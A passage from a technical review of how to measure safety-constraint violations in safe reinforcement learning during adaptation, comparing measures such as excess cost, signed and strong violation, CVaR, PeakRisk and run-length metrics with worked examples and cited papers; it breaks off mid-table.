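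*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) plots return against total violations. The plot shows how many violations each method had committed by the time it reached a given return, however long that took. In the paper's tasks a violation ends the episode, so the total counts failed episodes and doesn't measure how severe the violations were.

An average cost below the limit doesn't rule out frequent violations. Ma and colleagues also tested their method in 100 small grid worlds with random rewards and costs. Versions with a fixed penalty had an average cost below the limit from the second episode, yet their average number of violations kept rising throughout training. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the same penalty being too weak for some grids and too strong for others. Low costs in some grids offset high costs in others when averaged, but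 the violation count still included the grids where the agent was over the limit.

### How far they go over

An episode's excess cost is max(C_k − d, 0). The mean excess among violating episodes is

$$M = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(C_k - d,\, 0)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[C_k > d]}.$$

For A, the excesses are 95, 55, 25 and 5, so M is 180/4, or 45. If no episode goes over budget, M is undefined and should be reported as "no violations" rather than zero.

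M describes how bad a typical violation is, but it is misleading as a score because it can rise when an agent improves and fall when the agent gets worse. If A's fourth episode had a cost of 25 instead of 30, it would no longer violate the budget, and the total excess would fall from 180 to 175. But M would rise from 45 to about 58, because only three violating episodes would be left. If five of C's safe episodes had a cost of 26 instead of 5, C would be worse, but M would fall from 125 to about 22.

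V and M are much more useful together. Their product is the average excess cost per episode, with every safe episode counting as zero:

$$V \times M = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(C_k - d,\, 0).$$

Kwon and colleagues use this relation to explain an odd result with a simulated four-legged robot. Their A-Lag method went over budget in 18.4% of episodes and a rival, Safe AD, in 35.6%, but both had an average excess of about 2.2. This is because A-Lag's violations were larger, at about 12 over budget compared with about 6 for Safe AD. A-Lag therefore looks about twice as safe if only violation rates are reported, but no safer if only the average excess is.

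"Magnitude" can mean the average excess over the budget among violating episodes or among all episodes. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the violation rate, the violation magnitude and the average cost over training, which is a good set. For one standard method on a pushing task, these are 80.9%, 20.7 and 43.4. If the magnitude is averaged over violating episodes only, the average cost can't exceed the budget plus the rate times the magnitude (d + V × M), because safe episodes cost at most d. If the budget was 25, the usual figure in such benchmarks, that limit is 41.7, which is below the reported 43.4. The numbers would fit if the magnitude was averaged over all episodes, so it is safer not to multiply the reported rate by the reported magnitude.

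### Excess as a fraction of the budget

Dividing the average excess by the budget gives a number without units. Tomilin and colleagues call theirs cumulative violation, or CumViol. They define it as an integral over the whole of training. With N evenly spaced evaluations of the policy, it is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\max(E_i - d,\, 0)}{d},$$

where E_i is the policy's episode cost at evaluation i. They added the measure because two algorithms can end with the same reward and cost but differ greatly in how many violations they had on the way. Applied to logged episodes of equal length, the formula becomes total excess divided by K × d. For A that is 180/250, or 0.72, which means that the average excess was 72% of the budget.

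CumViol is easy to read, and a value of zero means the measured cost never exceeded the budget. Despite its name, it is an average, so adding safe episodes lowers it, just as it lowers the cost rate. Ten more safe episodes would halve A's CumViol to 0.36. The formula also fails when the budget is zero, as in the car-racing task, and a very small budget makes minor violations look large. An average excess of 5 gives a CumViol of 0.2 with a budget of 25, but 5 with a budget of 1.

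There is disagreement over whether cost within the budget should count at all. Ray and colleagues think it should, because equal sums of cost typically correspond to equal amounts of risk. But elsewhere in the same paper, they defend constraints because lowering cost further once a safety requirement is met doesn't make the system usefully safer, which supports counting only cost above the budget.

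Whether to use the total cost or the excess over the budget depends on what the cost represents. If each unit is a collision, the total is the better measure, because the twentieth collision does damage even when the budget is 25. If the cost is heat in a motor that is harmless up to a known limit, the excess is better. The two measures rank the invented methods B and C differently. C has the lowest total, at 210 against B's 280, but B has a much lower CumViol, at 0.12 against C's 0.50.

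Another limitation of CumViol for adaptation is that Tomilin and colleagues compute it from evaluation costs, not the costs of the learning episodes. The 0.72, 0.12 and 0.50 above come from the adaptation episodes themselves. If an evaluator had instead tested C only at episodes 1, 4, 7 and 10 and found the same costs as in the log, the costs would have been 5, 5, 5 and 20, and C's CumViol would have been zero.

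Averaging costs before subtracting the budget can also hide violations. With a budget of 25, nine test episodes with no cost and a tenth with a cost of 200 average 20, which is under budget and adds nothing to CumViol. Subtracting the budget from each episode first gives an excess of 175 for the tenth, or 17.5 per episode on average. To measure violations during adaptation, an evaluator should therefore calculate the excess for each logged episode before averaging.

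## Keeping safe episodes from cancelling unsafe ones

Theorists who study violations during learning usually work with a policy's expected cost, not with the cost of any one episode. Let J_k be the expected episode cost of the policy that the agent runs in episode k. The signed violation over K episodes is

$$V_{\text{signed}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (J_k - d),$$

and the strong violation is

$$V_{\text{strong}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(J_k - d,\, 0).$$

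The strictest standard is zero violation in every episode, which means J_k ≤ d for all k, or equivalently a strong violation of zero. Signed violation is also called "weak", "soft" or "cumulative" violation, and strong violation is also called "hard" or "positive" violation, so it helps to check where a paper's formula takes the positive part. A formula that does so only after summing over episodes still measures signed violation.

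Suppose the budget is 25 and expected costs alternate between 0 and 50. Each pair of episodes has one that is 25 under budget and one that is 25 over, so the signed violation is zero after every pair. After 100 episodes, the strong violation is 1,250.

The table gives both measures for the three invented methods, treating each episode's cost as its expected cost. The last two columns assume that each method continues at its final cost.

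| Method | Signed, 10 episodes | Strong, 10 episodes | Signed, 25 episodes | Strong, 25 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 105 | 180 | −120 | 180 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 75 | 75 |
| C | −40 | 125 | −115 | 125 |

As with the cost rate, C passes after ten episodes, and A passes if it runs longer. Each further episode at a cost of 10 cancels 15 of A's earlier violation, so A's signed total reaches zero at episode 17. By episode 25, only B fails, although it has never exceeded the limit by more than 3.

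Signed violation is the total adaptation cost minus K × d, so the two rank methods identically when every method runs for the same number of episodes.

Letting safe episodes offset unsafe ones makes sense for some costs. Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, defend it for supply chains and energy systems, where the long-run balance of supply and demand is what matters. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, reach the opposite conclusion using an example from power grids, where each violation puts mechanical or thermal stress on the equipment. An evaluator can decide whether offsetting is appropriate by asking whether a safe episode repairs the harm from an unsafe one, as stored energy can make up for a shortage. If a robot breaks a mug,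 careful behavior in other episodes doesn't repair it.

Even strong violation lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones to some extent, because it uses expected cost. The policy described earlier, which has a cost of 200 in one episode out of ten and none in the rest, has an expected cost of 20, so it has no strong violation under a budget of 25. Total excess cost is computed from the log and includes the bad episodes. On average, it is never lower than the strong violation, so an evaluator who uses it applies a stricter test than the theorists do.

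### Why Lagrangian methods pass the signed test

The Lagrangian, or primal-dual, approach, in which the agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, naturally produces alternating costs. Suppose an agent has a fast policy with a reward of 10 and a cost of 50, and a slow one with no reward and no cost. The agent prefers the fast policy when λ is below 0.2 and the slow one when λ is above 0.2. After each episode, λ changes by 0.01 × (cost − 25), where 25 is the budget, but it can't fall below zero.

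Starting from λ = 0, the agent goes fast, and λ rises to 0.25. The agent then goes slow, and λ falls back to 0. The costs alternate between 50 and 0 for as long as the agent runs. The best solution is a half-and-half mixture of the two policies, but no value of λ makes the agent strictly prefer the mixture, so it keeps switching between going over the budget and staying under it.

The same update rule explains why such an agent passes the signed test. With step size η, every episode raises λ by at least η(J_k − d), because stopping λ at zero can only make it higher. Adding up all K episodes gives

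$$V_{\text{signed}} \le \frac{\lambda_{K+1} - \lambda_1}{\eta}.$$

For a fixed η, the signed violation stays bounded if λ does. The inequality does not limit how much the costs fluctuate along the way. Real algorithms have to estimate J_k, which adds an error term.

In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) analysed four algorithms. For the two Lagrangian ones, they could bound only the signed violation, which they warned allows "error cancellations". They bounded the strong violation for the other two, OptCMDP and OptCMDP-bonus, which estimate the environment's dynamics and costs and solve a linear program for a new policy before each episode. Both bounds grow as the square root of K. The linear programs take a great deal of computation when there are many states, and most practical algorithms are closer to the Lagrangian kind, which had the weaker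 guarantee.

### Guarantees without offsetting

OptCMDP optimistically plans with the lowest costs consistent with its data, so it may go over budget until experience corrects its estimates. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduces OptPess-LP, an algorithm that is optimistic about reward but pessimistic about cost. The agent must start with a strictly safe policy, meaning one whose expected cost is below the budget d. It runs only this policy until its estimates are good enough to certify others, and then chooses the most promising policy whose pessimistic cost estimate is within budget. With high probability, no policy it runs has an expected cost above d.

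Keeping every episode safe means the agent gives up some reward. The bound on this loss, compared with the best policy within budget, grows as the square root of K. It is also inversely proportional to the gap between the budget and the safe starting policy's cost, because a policy that is only just safe leaves little room to explore. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents DOPE+, which gives the same safety guarantee with a tighter estimate of the possible error in the dynamics. Its bound on lost reward grows with episode length H as H^2.5, compared with H³ for earlier methods, which is about a 32-fold improvement for episodes of 1,000 steps.

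The assumption that a safe policy is known is hard to meet during adaptation, because the shift may have made the original policy, the obvious candidate, unsafe. In the earlier example, the frozen baseline incurs a safety cost of 40 per episode after the shift, which exceeds the budget of 25, so it cannot serve as the safe policy. A policy that keeps the robot still might, if standing still is safe.

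Liu and colleagues also offer a Lagrangian method, OptPess-PrimalDual, for agents that have no safe policy but know what cost one could achieve. They call its violation "bounded", meaning that it stays below a constant however large the number of episodes K becomes. But this bound applies to the signed violation. With a budget of 25, episode costs of 50, 0, 50, 0 would satisfy it, since the running total never exceeds 25.

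Zuo and colleagues bound the strong violation for FlexDOME, a Lagrangian method with two additions. The first is a safety margin that tightens the constraint and shrinks as the agent learns. The second rewards randomness in the policy and penalises large λ, so the policy shifts gradually between fast and slow as λ changes. They prove that the strong violation stays constant apart from logarithmic factors, while the bound on lost reward grows as K^(5/6). They list two earlier Lagrangian methods of this type with strong violation bounds of K^0.93 and K^(6/7).

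The proof requires the margin to shrink no faster than the errors it covers. Earlier analyses required only that the sum of the margins cover the sum of the errors, which again lets a surplus in some episodes offset a shortfall in others.

| Method | What the proof limits | Growth with K | Assumption about safe policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian methods, Efroni and colleagues | Signed violation | √K | A strictly safe one exists |
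| OptCMDP, Efroni and colleagues | Strong violation | √K | A safe one exists |
| OptPess-PrimalDual, Liu and colleagues | Signed violation | Constant | A strictly safe one exists, and the agent knows its cost |
| OptPess-LP, Liu and colleagues; DOPE+, Yu and colleagues | Expected cost in every episode | Zero violation | The agent has a strictly safe one |
| FlexDOME, Zuo and colleagues | Strong violation | Constant, apart from logarithms | A strictly safe one exists, and its distance from the limit enters the settings |

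All these guarantees apply to environments with finitely many states and actions and fixed dynamics, so they don't cover a neural network that controls a robot arm.

### Square-root growth and short adaptation periods

If the total violation over K episodes is at most c√K for some constant c, the average per episode is at most c/√K. Running 100 times as many episodes makes the bound on the total ten times larger and the bound on the average ten times smaller. The average violation therefore approaches zero as K grows, even though the total may keep growing. The total may also level off, since c√K is only an upper bound.

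The length of the long run depends on c. Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random environments with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode. Costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, so an episode can exceed a limit by at most 5. The main term in the OptCMDP bound is √(S·N·H⁴·K), where S is the number of states and N is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. With S = N = 20 and H = 5, this is 500√K if we set the omitted constants and logarithms to 1.

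| Episodes | Bound on total violation | Bound per episode | Largest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,581 | 158 | 50 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 50 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 5 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 0.5 | 5,000,000 |

For ten or a hundred episodes, the bound is far above the worst possible outcome, so it rules nothing out. It becomes informative only after 10,000 episodes. Josifovski and colleagues gave their robot arm 100 episodes per target, which is too few for the bound to be informative.

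Constant bounds have the same problem. Liu and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many episodes OptPess-LP spends running only its safe policy. In an environment of this size, if that policy is 1 under budget, the limit is about 25 million episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The actual number may be much smaller, but an agent that spent all ten adaptation episodes on its safe policy would have no violations and would not have adapted.

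FlexDOME's constant is even larger. In their proof, Zuo and colleagues assume the worst possible violation in every episode until the safety margin is small enough for some policy to satisfy the tightened constraint. By the published formula, this would take more than 10^27 episodes in their test environments. After 80,000 episodes, the length of their tests, the margin would still be about 4,900, while an episode's total can't exceed 5. They therefore multiplied the margin by 0.00001 in the experiments.

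With that scaling, FlexDOME had almost no violation in any episode, averaged over five seeds, while an ordinary Lagrangian method oscillated and its strong violation kept growing. This is encouraging evidence for the design, but it comes from the experiment, not the theorem, so an evaluator with a short adaptation period still has to measure the violations.

### Offsetting within an episode

Strong violation prevents safe episodes from offsetting unsafe ones, but low-cost steps can still offset a high-cost step in the same episode. Suppose the cost measures heat in a motor, and an episode with a budget of 100 has four steps with costs of 0, 0, 0 and 100. The episode is within budget, but if the motor burns out whenever a step's cost exceeds 25, a budget for the whole episode is the wrong test of safety.

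Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, set a limit τ for each step instead. Step-wise violation is

$$V_{\text{step}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\big(c(s_{k,h}) - \tau,\ 0\big),$$

where c(s_{k,h}) is the cost of the state that the agent occupies at step h of episode k. With τ = 25, the motor's step-wise violation is 75. The formula uses the states that the agent actually visits, so an evaluator can compute it from a log of step costs. If each unsafe step costs 1 and τ is zero, it equals the total adaptation cost.

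Xiong and colleagues' algorithm starts by treating every state as safe. As it finds unsafe states, it works backwards to mark the states from which every action might lead to one. The violation is at most of order √(ST), plus a fixed term, where S is the number of states and T is the total number of steps. Xiong and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this growth in general. If every unsafe state is over the limit by at least some fixed amount, the bound becomes constant. The violation can't be kept to zero because an agent with no prior knowledge can't tell which states to avoid until it has visited some of them.

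### Averaging over tasks

Violations can also cancel between one shift and the next. Khattar and colleagues study an agent that meets a sequence of tasks and learns a better starting policy from each. For N tasks, their task-averaged constraint violation is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\mathbb{E}[J_i(\hat\pi_i)] - d_i\big),$$

where π̂_i is the policy that the agent ends up with after a fixed number of learning steps on task i, J_i is its expected cost there, and d_i is that task's budget. If the final policies for four tasks have costs of 5, 5, 5 and 65 with a budget of 25, the average violation is −5. The fourth policy is 40 over.

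The proof bounds each task's violation by a quantity that can't be negative and then averages those quantities. The same limit should therefore hold even if under-budget tasks count as zero, so they can't cancel violations in other tasks. The limit shrinks with more learning steps per task, and with more tasks if their best policies are similar.

The measure also omits what happens during learning. On each task, Khattar and colleagues use an algorithm that improves reward while the constraint holds and reduces cost once it fails, but the average includes only the final policy. For adaptation, the measure therefore captures only final cost, and safe tasks can still offset unsafe ones.

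### When the dynamics keep changing

If the dynamics shift abruptly once and then stay fixed, the guarantees for fixed environments apply from the shift onwards, provided the agent knows when the shift happened and discards its old data. Gradual wear, repeated shifts and undetected changes need a different theory.

Ding and Lavaei allow the dynamics, rewards and constraints all to change between episodes. Their bound on signed violation grows with the cube root of the total change, and at a rate between K^(2/3) and K^(5/6), depending on the assumptions. A few abrupt shifts add only a limited amount to the total change, however long the run. But the agent needs to know an upper limit on that total in advance. It also needs either limits on the change within each block of episodes or a margin by which some policy can satisfy the constraint in every episode.

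To keep up with the changes, the algorithm periodically discards its policy and starts again with every action equally likely. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a robot arm each restart would cause new collisions.

In *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) proved "zero constraint violation" and gave a version of their method that doesn't need to be told the amount of change. Their violation measure is also signed. The algorithm aims for a slightly stricter constraint than the real one, so that later episodes build up enough slack to cancel earlier violations, as method A does by episode 17. The theorem for the version that is given the amount of change requires a minimum number of episodes, which is more than 10^50 for 20 states, 5 actions, 5 steps and a safe policy with a margin of 2.5.

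Bounds that don't let safe episodes offset unsafe ones cover narrower kinds of change. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) bounds positive violation by terms that grow with √K and with the amount of change, but only the rewards and constraints change, not the dynamics. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) describes a similar bound for bandits, which have no states to move between. It also cites a 2009 proof that if constraints can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can guarantee that average lost reward and average violation both approach zero.

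Some limit on the change is therefore necessary. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) proves that online learning, a simpler setting without dynamics, can achieve zero violation when the constraints change slowly. A robot that loses a leg between episodes does not meet that condition.

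## Measuring the worst episode and the longest run of violations

Some damage happens all at once. If a robot's frame bends in any episode with a cost above 100, the evaluator needs to know whether there was such an episode, and method A's total of 355 doesn't answer that. The simplest measure that does is the worst-episode cost, the highest cost of any single episode in the adaptation period:

$$C_{\max} = \max_{1 \le k \le K} C_k.$$

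The worst-episode measure is 120 for A, 28 for B and 150 for C. It suits harm that later good behaviour can't repair. It depends on only one episode, so C would still score 150 if its other nine episodes had each scored 149.

### The average of the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is less extreme. It comes from finance and is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. To compute it from a log, sort the K episodes from most to least costly and average the first m = αK of them:

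$$\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_{\alpha} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} C_{(i)},$$

where C₍₁₎ is the highest cost, C₍₂₎ the second highest, and so on. With ten episodes, the worst 10% is a single episode, so CVaR equals the worst-episode cost. At 100% it is the ordinary mean.

| Episodes averaged | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst one | 120 | 28 | 150 |
| Worst two | 100 | 28 | 85 |
| Worst five | 60 | 28 | 37 |
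| All ten | 35.5 | 28 | 21 |

A and C swap ranks between the first two rows, although both rows measure bad episodes. C had one terrible episode and its next worst had a cost of only 20, while A had several consecutive bad ones. An evaluator who picks α after seeing the log can therefore choose the winner. The notation can also mislead, because some papers label the worst 10% with α = 0.1 and others with α = 0.9. When the quantity is reward, the bad tail is the lower one.

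In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) used CVaR to check policies from five standard safe learning algorithms. They ran each finished policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest episode costs. In their illustration, a policy has a mean cost of 10, well within a budget of 25, but a CVaR of 100.

Real policies were worse than the example. On three simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 25, the worst tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also had a mean above the budget. The exception was CPO on a task where a robot has to reach goals among hazards, with a mean of 19 and a CVaR of 139.

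The ratio of CVaR to the mean shows how concentrated the cost is in the worst episodes. If costs can't be negative, the average of the worst tenth of episodes can be at most ten times the overall mean, and it reaches that limit only when the other episodes have zero cost. On a task in which a robot pushes a box, Tetteh and Fleming's own method had a mean of 20 and a CVaR of 204. That ratio is at the limit, allowing for rounding, so practically all the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes.

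Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR is within the budget. This would be a strict criterion on some tasks, since no method met it on any navigation task they tried, and harsher penalties mostly destroyed the return without bringing the CVaR under 130.

Several methods passed on simulated running tasks. Where every method fails, the CVaR values still differ between methods, so the evaluator should report them as well as whether each method passed.

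These tests used finished policies without random exploration, so the tail may look quite different during adaptation. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) study the learning phase in *SHAPO*, a paper on cautious policy updates. They say safe exploration should both keep cumulative cost low and avoid policies that have a low average cost but occasionally produce an episode with a very high one.

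For the second aim, they report percentiles of episode cost. A percentile is easier to explain than CVaR but doesn't measure the costs above it. If 96 episodes in 100 have zero cost and four have a cost of 1,000, the 95th percentile is zero, while the average of the worst 5% is 800. Mani and colleagues use the 95th percentile for a simulated four-legged robot but the 80th for a two-legged one, because the two-legged robot's 95th percentile stayed near one, the cost of a fall. They explain the switch, but the 80th percentile can't show whether falls in the worst fifth of episodes became rarer. It is safer to choose the percentile before the experiment.

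### Relapses

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) applies CVaR separately to changes over time within a run, the final results of different runs, and repeated episodes of one fixed policy. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) includes CVaR over repeated episodes of a fixed policy among its measures of risk after training.

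One of their measures over time uses drawdown, the fall in performance from its best level so far. For cost, the equivalent is the rise above the lowest episode cost so far. C's drawdown reaches 145 in episode 5. A's is zero throughout because its costs never rise, even though its first episode had a cost of 120. Drawdown is therefore good for finding relapses but not the burst of violations straight after a shift.

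The drawdown also depends on how often the evaluator measures. Measuring C only in episodes 1, 4, 7 and 10 would give a drawdown of 15. Chan and colleagues warn that this measure is comparable only between experiments with the same evaluation frequency.

### Bursts in a rolling window

Episode boundaries can split a burst of violations in two. PeakRisk, from *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, ignores the boundaries and takes the highest violation rate in any window of W consecutive steps:

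$$\text{PeakRisk} = \max_{t}\ \frac{1}{W}\sum_{k=t-W+1}^{t} v_k,$$

where v_k is 1 if step k is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The paper uses windows of 1,000 steps in runs of 20,000, computes PeakRisk for each of ten seeds, and reports the mean.

Suppose each unsafe step in the ten-episode example has a cost of 1 and each episode lasts 1,000 steps. A window that lines up with the worst episode gives 0.12 for A, 0.028 for B and 0.15 for C. But if A's 120 violations in episode 1 came late and its 80 in episode 2 came early, one window could contain all 200, and A's PeakRisk would be 0.2. C's PeakRisk can't be higher than 0.155, because the episodes on either side of its bad one have only 5 violations each. A can therefore have a higher PeakRisk than C even though C has the worst episode.

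The window length W determines what counts as a burst. Thirty unsafe steps in a row give a rate of 1 in a window of 30 steps, 0.3 in a window of 100 and 0.03 in a window of 1,000. Any violation gives a PeakRisk of 1 when W = 1, and PeakRisk equals the overall violation rate when W is the length of the whole run. A sensible window matches the time over which the harm builds up, such as the minutes a motor takes to overheat.

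Since PeakRisk is a maximum, it can't be lower than an average over windows of the same length. Yet for two of the paper's four variants, it is lower than the reported average violation rate in the 1,000 steps after each change of traffic conditions. The calculation must not have followed at least one of the two published formulas, so small differences in these numbers deserve little weight.

### Unbroken runs of unsafe steps

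A robot that clips the edge of a hazard 60 times for one step each has the same episode cost as one that sits in the hazard for 60 steps. If the hazard is a hot surface, the second robot is in much greater danger. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposed the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), a measure that distinguishes the two cases.

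The calculation needs a log of individual steps. In each batch of experience that the agent collects during training, the evaluator finds every unbroken run of steps with a cost and keeps the length of the longest. EMCC is the average of these lengths over M batches:

$$\text{EMCC} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L_m,$$

where L_m is the longest run in batch m.

The episode costs of A, B and C don't determine their EMCC, because the same cost can come from long or short runs of violations. Suppose A's runs last at most 10 steps and C's at most 3, while B spends 28 consecutive steps over the limit in every episode. The EMCC is then at most 10 for A, 28 for B and at most 3 for C. B therefore ranks last on EMCC, although it ranked first on every earlier measure of bad episodes.

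Eckel and colleagues used EMCC to compare on-policy and off-policy algorithms, with three seeds each. On-policy algorithms collect a fresh batch of episodes before each update, while off-policy algorithms also learn from old data and can update more often. In the benchmark, a batch covers 10 or 20 episodes for the on-policy methods but one for the off-policy methods. This makes the two groups hard to compare, because the longest run of violations tends to be longer when it is taken over more episodes.

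The number of episodes per batch can change EMCC a lot. Suppose an agent's longest run of violations is 60 steps in 5% of episodes and 2 steps in the rest. With one episode per batch, its EMCC is about 5. With 20 episodes per batch, 64% of batches contain at least one of the bad episodes, so EMCC is about 39, even though the agent behaves identically. Comparisons within either group are safer if the batches are the same size, but three seeds is few for any measure built on maxima.

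An agent can also have a low EMCC without avoiding danger. In Eckel and colleagues' results, the Lagrangian version of TRPO, a standard on-policy algorithm, scored low while still crossing the forbidden zone. If an agent crosses a zone quickly, each run of unsafe steps is short, however often it crosses.

EMCC also doesn't measure how severe each violation is. One safe step in the middle of a 101-step run of violations cuts the longest run to 50 steps. Doubling the number of control steps per second doubles EMCC, so run lengths are easier to compare in seconds. Because EMCC is an average over batches, a single run of 200 steps in one batch out of ten can add as little as 20 steps to it. For a short adaptation period, the evaluator should also report the longest single run.

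No later paper seems to have adopted EMCC. The idea is still useful where harm depends on continuous exposure, but few published values are available to compare a new result with.

### Why a maximum grows with the sample

The main weakness of worst-episode cost is that it tends to rise with the number of episodes, even if the agent is no more dangerous. If each episode independently has probability p of being severe, the chance of seeing at least one severe episode in n is

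$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With p = 1%, the chance of seeing at least one severe episode is about 10% in ten episodes and 95% in 300. An experiment reaches 300 episodes with only three tasks, ten seeds per task and ten episodes per seed. In the table, a severe episode has a cost of 500 and any other episode has a cost of 20, and the values are averages over many repetitions of the experiment.

| Episodes | Chance of a severe episode | Worst-episode cost | Mean of the worst 10% |
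|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 66 | 66 |
| 100 | 63% | 324 | 68 |
| 300 | 95% | 476 | 68 |

The worst-episode cost rises sevenfold, while CVaR hardly changes. This is a good reason to prefer CVaR when sample sizes differ, although CVaR estimated from only ten episodes is as noisy as the worst-episode cost.

Researchers who test language models have tried to forecast this growth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each of a set of prompts was to produce a harmful answer, fitted a line to the ten highest scores, and extended it to much larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly uses a test set to estimate the chance that the worst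 of n new prompts exceeds a threshold.

Both methods assume that test cases and later cases come from the same distribution. Episodes 1 and 10 of an adaptation period come from different distributions because the agent learns between them. An evaluator could treat each seed's worst episode as one draw, but most experiments have too few seeds to fit the tail of the distribution of worst episodes.

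Comparing worst episodes fairly therefore requires the same number of episodes, seeds and tasks for each method. If one method ran for longer, its log should be cut off where the shorter one ends, not randomly sampled, because a random sample could miss the dangerous start. If episodes vary in length and the adaptation period has a fixed number of steps, an agent that crashes early goes through more episodes and so has more chances of a bad one. The report should then give the episode counts, and PeakRisk also helps because its windows all have the same length.

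### Combining seeds

Suppose three seeds each incur cost in only one episode: 90 in episode 2 for the first seed, 60 in episode 4 for the second, and 30 in episode 7 for the third. "The maximum" could then mean any of three numbers.

| Order of operations | Result |
|---|---|
| Find each seed's worst episode, then average | 60 |
| Find the worst episode over all seeds | 90 |
| Average the seeds episode by episode, then find the peak | 30 |

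The average of the per-seed maxima is the best headline figure. It estimates how bad the worst episode of one adaptation period is likely to be, and adding seeds makes it more precise without pushing it up. The maximum over all seeds is also worth reporting, along with the number of episodes it was taken over, because it shows the worst episode observed. The peak of the averaged curve does not measure the worst episode, because averaging flattens the peaks of individual runs.

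Tetteh and Fleming compute CVaR for each training run and then average the results. Pooling the episodes from all runs first gives a figure at least as high, because the worst tenth of episodes can then come mostly from one bad run.

When a method must pass on every seed, the result depends on its worst seed. Tetteh and Fleming use such a rule, calling a method safe on a task only if every seed is tail-safe. Their own method failed on a two-legged walking task because one of its five seeds had a CVaR of 28.3, though its average was 10.7. A rival method passed with three seeds. If every seed had a 20% chance of failing, a method would pass 51% of the time with three seeds but only 33% of the time with five, so the extra seeds made the test harder for Tetteh and Fleming's method.

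No single number replaces the distribution of episode costs. With ten episodes, the evaluator can print the sorted costs. With hundreds, it is enough to count the episodes above each of several thresholds, as here for the invented methods.

| Method | Above 25 | Above 50 | Above 100 | Above 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A reader who knows that a robot's frame bends at 100 can see that only method B would have left it undamaged.

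### Worst episode, worst task or worst policy

"Worst case" can also refer to the worst task, meaning the one with the highest average cost. This matters when an agent has to adapt to many different environments. In the earlier example of four tasks with costs of 5, 5, 5 and 65, the worst task is the fourth. Xu and Zhu plot results for the worst of their test tasks. An average of 65 can include episodes that cost far more. The worst of 30 tasks will also usually have a higher average cost than the worst of three.

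The worst policy in expectation is the one with the highest expected cost among the policies that the agent runs while adapting (max J_k in the theory's notation). The per-episode constraint used by Moeini and colleagues, and also by Kwon and colleagues, limits this expected cost. A single episode can still exceed the limit, as in the earlier example of a policy with a cost of 200 in one episode out of ten. The "worst-case" bound from CPO, which Kwon and colleagues use in their analysis of the adaptive shield, also limits only the expected cost of the policy after an update.

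A single run isn't enough to estimate an expected cost, because it contains only one episode for each k. In a simulator, the evaluator can save a copy of the policy after each update and run each copy many times without further learning. On hardware, the practical estimate is the average over seeds at each episode number. With enough seeds, the peak of that averaged curve is a reasonable estimate of the worst expected cost, though not of the cost of the worst single episode. With only three seeds, one unlucky episode can determine the peak.

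## Checking that low cost is not due to failed learning or chance

We can add a fourth method, D, to the ten-episode example. D keeps the robot still, so its cost is zero in every episode. Although D has learned nothing, it does at least as well as A, B and C on every measure so far, from total adaptation cost to the longest run of violations.

Real agents can score well for the same reason. In Coursey and colleagues' running tasks, the agent is rewarded for distance and incurs a cost for speeding, so a poor policy usually has a low cost.

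### Low cost without learning

Coursey and colleagues tested up to eight methods on three simulated benchmarks, with five seeds per method. In the first, the runner loses or regains a leg every million steps over eight million steps. In the second, a four-legged robot loses both front legs or both back legs on the same schedule. The third, Safe Continual World, is the coffee mug experiment. The arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, with two million steps for each task, and then repeats the sequence. The mug stands between the arm and its goal, and each step with the mug lying flat adds 90 to the cost.

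PPO does not use the cost. CPO and PPO-Lag, the Lagrangian version of PPO, are standard safe learning methods. CPPO-PID is a variant of PPO-Lag whose penalty also depends on how fast the cost is rising. Experience replay takes half the data for each update from earlier experience, to limit forgetting. Safe EWC, which Coursey and colleagues proposed, adds elastic weight consolidation to PPO and subtracts five times the cost from the reward. The table gives results for the runner, averaged over its three conditions (intact, no front leg, no back leg).

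| Method | Final reward | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
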